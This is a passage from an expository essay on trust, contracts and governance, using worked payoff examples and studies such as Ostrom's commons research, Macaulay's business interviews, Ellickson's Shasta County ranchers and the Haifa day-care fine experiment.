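| Monitoring | Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users |
| Adjudication | Quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes |
| Sanctions | Small penalties at first, larger ones for repeated violations |
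| Changing the rules | Most of the people whom a rule affects can take part in changing it |

The other two principles concern the world outside the group. The government should recognise the users' right to make rules, and large systems should have several layers of organisation.

In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam compared irrigation systems governed by farmers with systems run by government agencies. After accounting for environmental differences, he found that the farmers' systems were in better physical condition, brought more water to the fields at the far end and produced more crops. The farmers relied on formal governance that they had set up themselves, as well as goodwill. They held annual meetings, created posts for monitors and punished people who broke the rules.

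The wider evidence is favourable but not conclusive. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 cases as successes or failures. For every principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as went against it. The studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), but the nine purely theoretical ones averaged only 2.33, so most of the criticism came from people who were not reporting field evidence. However, many cases had no information on several of the principles, and a community that is already cooperative may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to look after its forest. The reviewers also worked at Ostrom's university, Indiana, though they took precautions, such as using the lower score when two coders disagreed about a study.

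Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people draw on a shared resource. When participants could pay to fine one another but could not talk, they fined so much that the cost cancelled out much of what they had gained. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt a sanctioning system earned 90% of the best possible return after subtracting the fines. These groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, but the experiment still shows that the power to punish can be wasteful when people have not agreed on how to use it.

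### What a contract cannot cover

The calculation for B's fine assumed that the rule defines a good job and that an inspector can recognise one. Suppose instead that the task is to write a report, and the inspector can count the pages but can't tell whether B checked the facts. Of the 10 units that a good report brings A, 3 come from having the pages and 7 from being able to rely on them. Even if the inspector always catches missing pages and the fine is enormous, the rule gets A only the pages. A selfish B would skip the checking and A would receive 3 units. Since 3 is less than 4, A keeps the task.

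Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract if it can't state the right action for every circumstance, or if its enforcer can't check whether somebody took that action. UNSW's *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains that nobody can write a contract that anticipates every relevant event.

The formal theory began with the question of why one firm would ever buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Hart (2016), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls that he and Sanford Grossman wondered about this in the early summer of 1983. In a 1986 paper that Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) calls the cornerstone of Hart's work on the subject, they argued that ownership matters because the owner of an asset has the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide how to use it in situations that the contract does not cover. Hart developed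 the idea further with John Moore.

In the case of the supplier who made a mould for a single customer's order, suppose the customer could spend 30 on adapting its factory. This would bring in an extra 50, but only if somebody later adjusts the mould in ways that nobody can describe in advance. If the supplier owns the mould, it can refuse to adjust it without a share of the proceeds. If they split the 50 equally, the customer would get 25 for an outlay of 30, so it does not invest, and the two lose a joint gain of 20. If the customer owns the mould, it can take it to another workshop and keep the whole 50, so it invests. But the supplier then has less reason to come up with improvements to the mould. That is why Hart holds that residual control rights have a best allocation, "like any other good", and that it differs from case to case.

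Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a well-known objection to this theory. They showed that the parties do not have to describe every event in advance. If they can foresee how much the possible outcomes will be worth to them, they can in theory sign a contract that gives each of them an incentive to report truthfully later. This is a serious objection to deriving ownership solely from the fact that some events are hard to describe, and according to an article on VoxEU, it led Hart to largely abandon residual control rights in his later work. The argument is less useful to A in practice, because A would need to design such a contract and have a court willing to enforce it, all to get one report written.

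Giving someone control also does not determine how they will use it. The customer who owns the mould may treat the supplier badly in a situation the contract does not cover, so the supplier has to depend on the customer's character or wish to do business again.

### Paying for what is easy to count

A bonus for extra pages can lead B to stop checking facts, while a penalty for short reports may leave B's checking no worse. Suppose B has ten hours for the report and likes writing and checking equally. Writing a page takes an hour, and checking it takes another. An unchecked page is worth 1 unit to A and a checked page is worth 3, so B can produce ten unchecked pages worth 10 units or five checked pages worth 15.

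On a flat fee, B loses nothing by checking, so even a slight preference for good work leads B to write five pages and check them. Suppose A then offers a bonus of 0.2 units per page. B would earn a bonus of 2 by writing ten pages but only 1 by writing and checking five, so B stops checking. The report is now worth 10 to A instead of 15, and A has also paid the bonus of 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. An employer who rewards the task that is easy to measure draws effort away from other tasks. The usual example is a school that pays teachers by test results and gets less teaching of anything the tests leave out, such as creativity. Holmstrom and Milgrom could therefore explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. Better courts would not remove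 the problem, because B breaks no rule by writing ten unchecked pages.

Fixed pay, though, gives a lazy B no reason to write anything. The flat fee worked in the example because B was willing to do a proper job for no extra reward, and A has to judge whether that is true of a particular B.

### Who checks the inspector

The example has so far assumed that the inspector is honest, but B has a reason to offer a bribe. If caught, B stands to lose 16 units, and so would pay almost that much for a favourable report. If an auditor discovers half of all bribes, the penalty for taking one must exceed 32 units to deter the inspector from accepting a bribe of up to 16. That is twice the penalty B faces. The auditor can also be bribed, and will be offered larger bribes because the inspector has more to lose than B.

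Grossi and colleagues describe this regress in general terms. Each layer of enforcement consists of rules that people can break, so it seems to need another layer above it. In a chess tournament, a committee may annul a match that the referee handled badly, but the committee can also fail to act. The series ends only at a layer whose members cannot break the rules or whose violations go unpunished, as when a supreme court makes a wrong decision that nobody can overturn.

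They thought that electronic institutions could usually stop after one layer, because the designer programs the referee and can rely on it to apply the rules. They allowed in a footnote that this might change if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers. An institution that uses another company's language model as its inspector has more or less hired such an agent.

Even a checking program with no interests of its own can be wrong. In Ghoroghi's building, a faulty sensor could make the program block a harmless command or allow a dangerous one. He therefore wants the program to report its margin of error and log its decisions, and he wants human adjudicators to hear appeals and compensate anyone it wrongly blocked. He warns that agents who know the margins may learn to exploit them. Maintaining all this also uses up some of the same 12 units.

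Ostrom's communities deal with the regress differently. Their monitors answer to the users, so the people being monitored also watch the monitors. This works best where users can see what the monitors are doing, and it can fail if a majority wants the monitors to ignore its own violations. In an interview quoted in Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom's revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014), Ostrom said that people cooperate readily when they trust others to be trustworthy, "including their officials". Incentives can discipline an official up to a point. Beyond it, members have to rely on the official's character, which is trust in the full sense, but in the official instead of in one another.

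### A contract that carries itself out

Some programmers hoped to do without officials. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep and check together, so that no single computer can alter it unnoticed. Some blockchains can also store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met.

Suppose B locks a deposit of 7 units in such a program, which returns it to B if the report is good and sends it to A if the report is bad. A then doesn't have to trust B to pay the fine or a court to collect it, and neither has to trust a bank with the deposit. Since 7 is more than 6, B will do the job properly, as long as the program can tell a good report from a bad one.

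The program can register that B delivered a file at noon, but not whether the facts in the file are right, so the inspector still has to supply that information. B would pay up to 7 units for a false report that the work was good, and A would pay up to 7 for a false report that it was bad. The program guarantees the fine once the inspector says the work was bad, but it doesn't raise *q*, the chance that the inspector catches bad work. If the inspector catches only one case in five, the deposit still has to exceed 30.

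A and B also have to trust the code, which most people can't read. The program is still an incomplete contract, and it has no judge to interpret it. When a paper contract leads to an absurd result, a court may ask what the parties meant, but the program runs as written. Of the elements of formal governance, the program has explicit rules, automatic sanctions, and monitoring of whatever happens on the blockchain. It has no way to settle disputes or change the rules unless its designers add one, in which case A and B have to trust whoever holds those powers.

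Rao (2025), in *Beyond Szabo Scaling*, recalls that people often talked of "trustless" systems between about 2009 and 2013, and says that the usual term is now the more modest "trust-minimizing". Bitcoin deliberately limits what its programs can do, partly to minimize trust, while Ethereum allows far more complicated ones. Rao also points to stablecoins, digital coins whose value follows an ordinary currency. If B's deposit is in coins that follow the dollar, A and B depend on the US government or a company, the kind of third party that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

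Ethereum faced the question of maintainers early on. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and drained about a third of its money. The code had allowed the withdrawals, so on a strict reading nobody had broken the contract. After weeks of argument, most of the people who ran the network adopted a change that returned the investors' money. A minority refused and kept using the old record, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

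## Repeated dealing, reputation and social norms

If A and B expect to work together again, they have less need for an inspector or a deposit, because A can respond to a betrayal by giving B no more work. This is informal enforcement, which is pressure to cooperate that comes from the threat of lost future dealings, lost reputation or disapproval. It differs from trust because it gives A assurance, and from formal governance because it doesn't use written rules or officials.

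### When the next job is worth more than cheating on this one

Suppose that after each task there is a chance *d* that A will have another for B. A entrusts every task to B until B betrays A, and keeps every task after that. B still cares only about B's own payoff.

1. By betraying, B gets 16 units from this job instead of 10, a gain of 6.
2. In every later round, B gets 4 from other work instead of 10, a loss of 6.
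3. The chance of a second job is *d*, the chance of a third is *d*², and so on. B can therefore expect *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … later jobs, which adds up to *d* / (1 − *d*).
4. B honours the trust if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

6 × *d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 6, that is, *d* ≥ 0.5.

If *d* is 0.8, B can expect four more jobs. Honouring the trust every time is worth 50 units to B on average, while betraying now is worth 32 (16 from this job and 4 from each of the four later jobs). If *d* is only 0.3, betraying is worth more, at 17.7 units against 14.3.

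A's threat is believable because, if A expects B to betray again, it does better to keep the task. But the threat is harsher than it needs to be, and if a job went wrong by accident, A would permanently lose a good partner. With *d* at 0.8, A could deter betrayal by withholding only the next two jobs. B would expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 jobs at 6 units each, or 8.64 units, which is more than the 6 units it gains from a betrayal.

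The argument fails if everyone knows which job is the last. If there will be exactly ten, B has nothing to lose by betraying A on the tenth, so A won't give B that job. B then has nothing to lose on the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. This could be a problem in any trade from which people retire. Diamond merchants seem to avoid it. According to the legal scholar Barak Richman, they stay honest up to their final deal so that their children can take over a valuable livelihood.

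### When word gets around

B may never work for A again and still have something to lose. Suppose B does one job each for a series of clients, and let *d* be the chance that another client will follow this one. Let *r* now stand for the chance that all of B's later clients learn of a betrayal. Otherwise none of them does. Clients who have heard keep their tasks, so B loses 6 units per later job, but only if the news gets out. B honours the trust when

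*r* × 6 × *d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 6, that is, *r* ≥ (1 − *d*) / *d*.

| Chance of another client (*d*) | Later jobs B can expect | Chance that later clients must hear (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | Not even certainty is enough |

Low turnover can make up for poor information. B has reason to be honest in a trade where people stay for decades, even if most betrayals go unreported, but where people move on quickly, most betrayals have to become known. If *d* is below 0.5, even perfect information won't keep B honest, because B has too little future business to lose.

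When *d* is 0.8, the lost business works like a fine of 24 units. An inspector who could impose that fine would also need to catch about one betrayal in four. But B can lose 24 units of future work even with no savings to pay a fine. Clients can also act without proof that would convince a court. If A discovers six months later that B never checked the facts in a report, A can still warn other clients.

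However, anyone can pass on a rumour without hearing B's side. If there is a chance *e* after any honest job that a false rumour ruins B, the *r* needed to keep B honest rises to (1 − *d*) / *d* + 2*e*. With *d* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.1, it goes from 0.25 to 0.45. The required *r* rises both because honesty no longer fully protects B and because B has less of a future to protect when the next rumour may take everything.

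### Settling disputes without the courts

Business people seem to rely on this kind of pressure a good deal. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 business people and lawyers, nearly all of them connected with companies that had plants in Wisconsin. Large companies usually planned their big deals carefully, but for routine orders, buyer and seller often exchanged printed forms with conflicting small print, and neither read the other's. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from four years in the 1950s. In each year, at least 59.5% of them lacked agreed terms or a binding contract.

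Macaulay found that when something went wrong, people rarely mentioned the contract, even if they had a detailed one. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to pay only the seller's main expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to the lost profit. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers he asked about lawsuits had been through a contract trial. One of them said you don't read clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again".

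Macaulay found that the same salesman and purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Buyers gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings, and some issued "report cards" that alerted a supplier's top managers to poor grades. He also found two widely shared norms, that a firm keeps its commitments and that it stands behind its product. Perhaps the most common contract dispute to reach the appeal courts came from dealers whose manufacturer had ended their franchise. This fits the logic of repeated dealing, since such a dealer has no future business with the manufacturer to protect.

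The law can still affect behavior when lawsuits are rare. In the original example, B never pays the certain fine of 7 units, because the threat of it is enough to deter B. Macaulay noted that legal rights can influence a negotiation even when nobody mentions them. He also called his findings preliminary and warned that his sample might be biased.

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) examines whether the law affected how neighbours in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray cattle. In "closed range" parts of the county, owners had to pay for any damage their cattle did on other people's land. In "open range" parts, they generally owed nothing if the land was unfenced and the cattle had strayed by accident. Ellickson interviewed 73 landowners, officials, lawyers, insurance staff and others. If the law had governed these disputes, neighbours should have settled them differently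 in the two kinds of area, but he found no sign that they did. Almost everyone thought owners were responsible for their animals, regardless of the law. In most years nobody in the county sued over stray cattle.

Neighbours put up with minor damage and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, which also covered matters like water supply and fence repairs. One landowner lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a rancher's cattle. He turned down the rancher's offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt. People who repeatedly let their cattle stray faced gossip first, then threats or violence against their animals. Six landowners had threatened to kill stray animals, Ellickson learned of two people who had shot some, and one rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull. Informal enforcement can be harsher than a fine because no official limits the penalties.

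Informal pressure also had little effect on people who didn't care what their neighbours thought. One large rancher ignored both the gossip and a complaint to the cattlemen's association. The association's president explained that the man hadn't been in the county very long, though he had lived there for ten years. Ellickson found only two cattle disputes in the area he studied in which the victim had gone to a lawyer, and local people regarded all four parties as outsiders or oddities.

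*Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book, notes that he sometimes suggests that the law affects informal order. His earlier article gives an example: county officials could get ranchers to control their cattle by threatening to close the range. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, objects that Ellickson's rational-actor model is flawed. Some ranchers' comments support this objection. One insisted on paying for a neighbour's ruined corn because he "felt responsible", and others thought it was simply wrong to take free grass. If they meant it, some of the good behaviour in Shasta County came from character, and neighbours who relied on that character were trusting one another.

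Diamond dealers in New York have built an organisation around their reputations. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes a club of 2,000 dealers who seal a deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" (roughly, "luck and blessing"). Members must take their disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club fines or expels anyone who goes to court instead. The arbitrators keep a judgment secret if the loser pays promptly, so a dealer can lose an honest dispute without being ruined but risks exposure by refusing to pay. In the terms of the example, this keeps *r* high for cheats and *e* low for everyone else.

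The club adds written rules where reputation works badly. A buyer can make an offer for a stone by signing a sealed envelope, and the offer normally stands until one o'clock the next day. A buyer who had second thoughts could avoid the seller's call until then, and nobody could prove it was deliberate. So a seller who can't reach the buyer may write an acceptance on the envelope and have a board member certify the time. Bernstein's club has formal governance, even though the state does not run it. The courts help by refusing to hear cases that members have agreed to arbitrate.

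Historians disagree about how much the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh century, relied on courts. The merchants depended on agents in distant Mediterranean ports, who could easily cheat them. Using letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue, the economist Avner Greif argued that the merchants formed a coalition whose members shared news about agents and all refused to employ any agent who had cheated one of them.

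Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reply that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that such a coalition existed. In their view, some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership and was open to others, and traders also used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. Greif had already answered an earlier version of their argument in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He analysed the surviving sources quantitatively and concluded that the law played only a marginal part in controlling distant agents. He also complained that his critics cited legal actions that had nothing to do with trade.

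Both sides accept that reputation mattered, but they disagree about how far it spread. If Greif is right, an agent who cheated one merchant could no longer find work with any merchant in the coalition, so *r* was high. If merchants were only loosely connected, perhaps only the victim's contacts would have heard, and merchants would have had more use for courts. Shasta County is a safer example of cooperation that does not depend on the law, because Ellickson could compare places with different laws.

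### Why it gets harder as groups grow

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. Few people can keep mental accounts with 99 others the way the ranchers did with their neighbours.

News also has to reach more people in a larger group. Suppose B can expect to do ten more jobs before leaving the group, each for a member picked at random. B gains 6 units from a betrayal and loses 6 units with each lost job, so B stays honest if at least one in ten possible clients would turn B away. In a group of ten, B has nine possible clients, including A, so A's refusal is enough even if A tells nobody. In a group of 100, ten people have to know about the betrayal. In a group of 1,000, 100 people have to know, and most of them have never met A and have no particular reason to believe A's story. A large group can deal with this by keeping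 records, controlling membership and appointing arbitrators, but doing so introduces formal governance.

Fast growth makes matters worse because so many people are new. If a company grows from 50 people to 100 in a year and nobody leaves, only about a quarter of its pairs of colleagues (1,225 of 4,950) were both there at the start. Colleagues who don't know each other are often right to be cautious, though they may doubt each other's ability and judgement more than their honesty. For example, a manager has little basis for letting a team leader who arrived last week set the team's plans alone.

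But caution takes time. The manager has to ask for more detailed plans and review them, and the team leader has to make the work easy to check. When several managers must approve a decision, a team may build something it considers unnecessary because getting permission to drop it would take longer. If people already trust one another's judgement, they can divide up an urgent problem and work on their parts without checking on each other.

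Companies can build trust with newcomers faster by giving them trial tasks under closer supervision and arranging regular one-to-one meetings. Newcomers can help by reporting problems before anyone else finds them. But most of this takes time for each pair of people, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of employees. Companies can save some of that time by having leaders explain their thinking to everyone at once and by reviewing many projects in one meeting. Such reviews are also a form of monitoring, so a growing company is likely to end up with more governance even if its managers would prefer to rely on trust.

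### Teams with no shared past

People can sometimes cooperate well without knowing each other. A film crew may consist largely of strangers who work together for a month and then split up. In 1996 Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer introduced the term "swift trust" for the trust found in temporary groups like this. Members begin by acting as if they trusted one another, then check whether that trust is justified and adjust.

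Strangers have no shared history to go on, so they judge one another by category. A may know only that B is a qualified electrician, but that is enough for A to hand over the task if A thinks most electricians do a job properly. Familiar routines also help. If everyone knows what usually happens in a "status update", strangers can hold one without first working out how to behave.

Swift trust is a good counterexample to the idea that trust always takes a long time to build, but a less clear example of cooperation without any prospect of future dealings. Members of a temporary film crew have careers that continue after it disbands, and a camera operator who lets one crew down may have trouble joining the next. To the extent that the others count on this, they have assurance rather than trust. Some researchers go further and call swift trust a substitute for trust, or merely a way of managing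 risk.

Swift trust is also fragile. People may base their first impressions on little more than someone's clothes or tone of voice, and they may overlook evidence that the impression was wrong. If a member clearly breaks the group's norms, the others have no good past experience with that member to weigh against the breach. Teams whose members work far apart seem to need continued communication to maintain swift trust.

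### Three questions for mixed cases

In cases like these, asking three questions is more useful than choosing between the labels "trust" and "governance". Why does the person cooperate? Who, if anyone, enforces the cooperation? Did anyone set the terms beforehand? The table gives answers for two versions of the running example and three of the groups described above.

| Case | What moves the cooperator | Who enforces | Terms fixed beforehand? |
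|---|---|---|---|
| B is conscientious | Character | Nobody | Not necessarily |
| B faces a certain fine | Fear of the fine | An official | Yes |
| Wisconsin manufacturers | Future orders, personal ties, belief in keeping commitments | Customers and colleagues | Goods and price usually, the rest often not |
| Shasta County ranchers | Neighbourliness, reputation, fear of retaliation | Neighbours | By custom, not in writing |
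| New York diamond dealers | Future trade, club membership | The club and its arbitrators, then other dealers | Yes, in the club's rules |

The answers can vary independently. Diamond dealers have written rules and arbitrators, but they obey them largely because they want future business, as the Wisconsin salesman does. The first question is the hardest for an outside observer to answer, since a rancher who fears gossip may behave exactly like one who feels responsible.

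Suppose now that A finds B on a website where clients give public scores out of five. The scores give B a reason to do the work well even if B takes no pride in it, because other clients can hire someone else if B's scores are low. Nobody has defined a four-star job in advance, so each client decides after seeing the result. The enforcement is informal but well recorded, much like a public version of Macaulay's report cards.

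If one betrayed client in four writes a review and all later clients read it, *r* is 0.25, which is just enough when *d* is 0.8. But if B can open a new account under another name, *r* drops to about zero however many clients complain. Opening an account takes a person a few minutes and a language-model agent perhaps less. Rivals can also post false reviews, which raises *e*.

The website's owner might respond by checking identities, hearing appeals against false reviews and removing anyone whose average falls below a published score of 4. The owner is then an official enforcer, and the minimum score is a term B knew beforehand, so this part of the system is formal governance. B may still be motivated only by the score, which would matter if B were about to retire.

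## Whether formal rules weaken trust or support it

In the examples so far, a rule has changed what B earns but not B's character. A conscientious B does the job properly with or without an inspector, so a needless rule wastes the cost of inspection at worst. Real people, however, may resent a rule. A cashier who sees a camera installed over the till may start to care less about looking after the money. Crowding out occurs when introducing a rule, fine or check weakens people's own willingness to cooperate.

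Firms often use contracts and trust together, and Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, describes the debate over how each affects the other. Researchers usually ask whether contracts and trust are substitutes or complements. This question can be about whether a contract lowers or raises the amount of trust, or about whether it makes existing trust less or more useful. The two can have different answers. For example, with the certain fine of 7 units, A no longer needs a good opinion of B, but A may still think just as well of B.

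### How a rule could do harm

Suppose B would gain 6 units by betraying A, but would feel guilt as bad as losing 7. B therefore does the job properly. A then brings in an inspector who catches half of all betrayals and fines B 6 units for each, an average fine of 3. If B's guilt would be as strong as before, betrayal now carries a total penalty of 10. But if B resents the inspection and the guilt shrinks to 2, the total is only 5, and B betrays. Removing the inspector would then leave B with even less reason to behave, unless B's conscience recovered. Raising the average fine above 4 would prevent the betrayal. So even if crowding out occurs and makes a small fine backfire, a larger fine can still work.

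B's conscience may shrink because B takes the inspection as an accusation. B may also conclude that A has caught other people cheating, which may discourage anyone who cooperates only as long as others do. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, cite experiments by Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions could reduce cooperation, particularly among people who had trusted each other strongly beforehand. The sanctions seem to have led players to suspect that the others were unfriendly.

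A fine can also look like a price. Once skimping on A's job carries a fine of 6 units if an inspector notices, B may come to see it as something A allows for a fee rather than something B ought not to do.

The last objection is that a rule, like the camera over the till, can stop A from finding out that B would have behaved well anyway, even if B's character never changes. After using inspectors for ten years, A may have no more reason to trust B than on the first day.

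### How a rule could help

A rule can limit what A stands to lose. Suppose an insurer promises to pay A 3 units if B betrays the trust. A now risks losing 1 unit instead of 4 to gain 6, so entrusting the task is worthwhile if B's chance of honouring the trust is above about 14%, rather than 40%. If A thinks that 20% of strangers are honest, A would entrust the task to a stranger only with the insurance.

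The insurance also does nothing to reduce B's temptation to do a bad job. If B does a good job anyway, A learns something about B's character that A would not have learned if B had been certain to be fined for a bad one. So a rule that protects A from loss and a rule that punishes B both make A willing to go ahead, but the first can help A learn about B's character and the second can prevent it.

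Written terms can also protect a relationship by preventing misunderstandings. Without them, A might expect B to check every fact in a report while B thinks A wants a quick draft, and A would then feel cheated even though B meant no harm. Supporters of contracts add that partners learn about each other while they negotiate and carry out a deal.

A sanction can also protect an existing habit of good behaviour. Deschamps and Pénin point out that people follow many norms on the understanding that others do too. If everyone sees a few people break a rule and go unpunished, the rest may feel foolish for keeping it.

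### Late parents in Haifa and Asnières

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on crowding out, a 20-week study in 1998 of parents who were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not come. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine ended at the start of week 17, and the other four centres never had one.

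| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres, fined in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres, never fined | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness in the six centres doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. It dipped to 6.5 in the first week of the fine, then climbed to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks.

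Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In the one that gave the paper its title, parents had seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt they should not abuse her patience. The fine turned her time into a service with a price, and people may buy as much of a service as they like. This is crowding out in the full sense. It does not easily account for the last four weeks, when the fine was gone and parents could have gone back to feeling guilty, so the economists have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

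The other explanation works even if parents feel no guilt about being late. Their agreement with the centre was an incomplete contract, since it gave the closing time but not the consequences of missing it. As far as the parents knew, a centre might expel the child of someone who was late too often. The fine suggested that they risked nothing worse than a charge of 10 shekels. Selfish parents would then come later and later to test whether anything else would happen, and they would have no reason to stop when the centres removed the fine. This fits both the gradual rise in lateness and the last four weeks, when lateness stayed high, fairly well. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot rule out either explanation, so the most famous example of crowding out may not be crowding out.

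*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres, this time recording each family separately. Lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine and rose further after the fine was removed. The families who were late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. It seems more likely that people who find lateness convenient were taking advantage of a low price than that conscientious parents were losing their scruples, but the evidence is hardly decisive.

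Results from one French town differ from those in Israel. Asnières-sur-Seine, which runs 32 after-school centres, began fining late parents in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin report that late pick-ups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had first consulted parents through a working group and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude the child.

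Because these features were introduced together, nobody can tell which of them mattered. Deschamps and Pénin stress the consultation and the appeal to the staff's feelings. But on the selfish explanation of the Haifa results, the threat of exclusion would have been enough, because parents in Asnières knew they could face worse than a fine. There was also no comparison group of centres without fines. Lateness was much rarer to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups against roughly 5% in Haifa, so the parents who were still late in Asnières may have been an unusual group.

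Other researchers described a day care like those in Haifa to people in an online survey. Respondents said they would be less inclined to be late if there were a fine, and they went back to their earlier answers when it was removed. People may not know how they would really behave. Still, the safest conclusion is that a small, flat fine for late parents can backfire, and has done so twice, both times in the same country and under the same researchers.

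### Control and contracts in the laboratory

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the accusation more directly in an experiment published in 2006. An agent had 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal, who received two points for each point given. Before that, the principal chose whether to impose a minimum or leave the agent free. Each agent stated in advance what they would give in either case. The minimum the principal could impose differed between groups.

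| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A selfish agent gives nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when one is set, so controlling selfish agents can only help the principal. But many agents gave less when a principal controlled them, and with minimums of 5 and 10 these losses outweighed the gains from selfish agents. Many of the agents who gave less saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 themselves, agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. Agents seem to have resented the principal's decision to restrict them, not the restriction itself. With a minimum of 20, the principal gained from control because it forced so much more out of the selfish agents.

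Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner later repeated the two lower-minimum versions four times with 476 participants. They also found hidden costs of control, but these were mostly smaller than in the original and usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. Some people do respond badly to being controlled, but a principal who removes every safeguard because they assume most people will respond this way is probably making a mistake.

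In experiments published in 2002, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan had participants play trust games in which some could use binding contracts and others only non-binding ones. They later took the contracts away. People who had cooperated under binding contracts tended to credit the contract for their partner's good behaviour, and trust fell when the contract was gone. Non-binding contracts did less damage to trust. Magee explains in *Doing Away with Lawyers* that an informal promise sets a standard of behaviour and still lets each side infer that the other's motives are good.

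The people with binding contracts may not have made a mistake, since they had seen their partners behave well only when a contract required it. But if A will one day have to deal with B without a contract, A has a reason to leave some of the early work unprotected, preferably a part whose loss would do little harm, to learn how B behaves without one.

These results suggest that rules weaken trust, but people may feel differently about rules they have chosen. In an experiment published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, 84 people played 30 rounds of a public goods game and chose before each round which of two groups to join. In one group, members could pay to punish or reward each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. The other group had no sanctions. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end more than nine in ten had joined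 it and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

Many participants raised their contributions as soon as they moved, so cooperative people gathering in one place does not fully explain the result. It shows that people can come to prefer sanctions once they have seen the alternative. But members who counted on the threat of punishment had only assurance, so we can't conclude that they trusted each other. Testing whether trust had also grown would require removing the sanctions and observing how members behaved, as Malhotra and Murnighan did with their contracts.

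### Why moderate enforcement may be worst

Some of these differences may come from how strongly the rule is enforced. Bohnet, Frey and Huck argue in *More Order with Less Law* (2001) that weak and strong enforcement can both produce good behaviour, while moderate enforcement produces bad behaviour. Their reasoning also applies to A's task.

Suppose A can take B to court after a betrayal. If A wins, the court makes B do the job properly and pay legal costs of 2 units, so A ends with 10 and B with 8. If A loses, A ends with nothing and B with 16. As in the model, B is either honest and never betrays, or selfish and maximises their average payoff, and A can tell which.

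1. A selfish B gets 10 by honouring the trust. By betraying it, B gets 16 minus 8 times the chance that A wins. So a selfish B behaves only if A's chance of winning is above 75%.
2. If a selfish B is going to betray, entrusting the task is worth 10 times A's chance of winning. That is more than the 4 from keeping the task if the chance is above 40%.
3. Between 40% and 75%, therefore, A entrusts the task to a selfish B while fully expecting to be betrayed.

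| A's chance of winning in court | Whom A entrusts | An honest B earns | A selfish B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Honest Bs only | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | Anyone | 10 | 12, by betraying |
| 90% | Anyone | 10 | 10, by honouring |

Bohnet and colleagues assume that a disposition spreads if it pays better than the alternative. With weak courts, A has to be careful, so honest people get the work and honesty spreads. With middling courts, A stops caring who B is, and honest people earn less than cheats. With strong courts, everyone behaves and character no longer matters. The economists give microfinance as an example of the first case, since lenders who cannot take collateral from poor borrowers work hard to judge their character. A laboratory experiment by Bohnet and colleagues supported the prediction that weak enforcement strengthens trustworthiness and middling enforcement weakens it. But a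 laboratory session is a short time for character to change, so participants may only have changed their minds about what was sensible.

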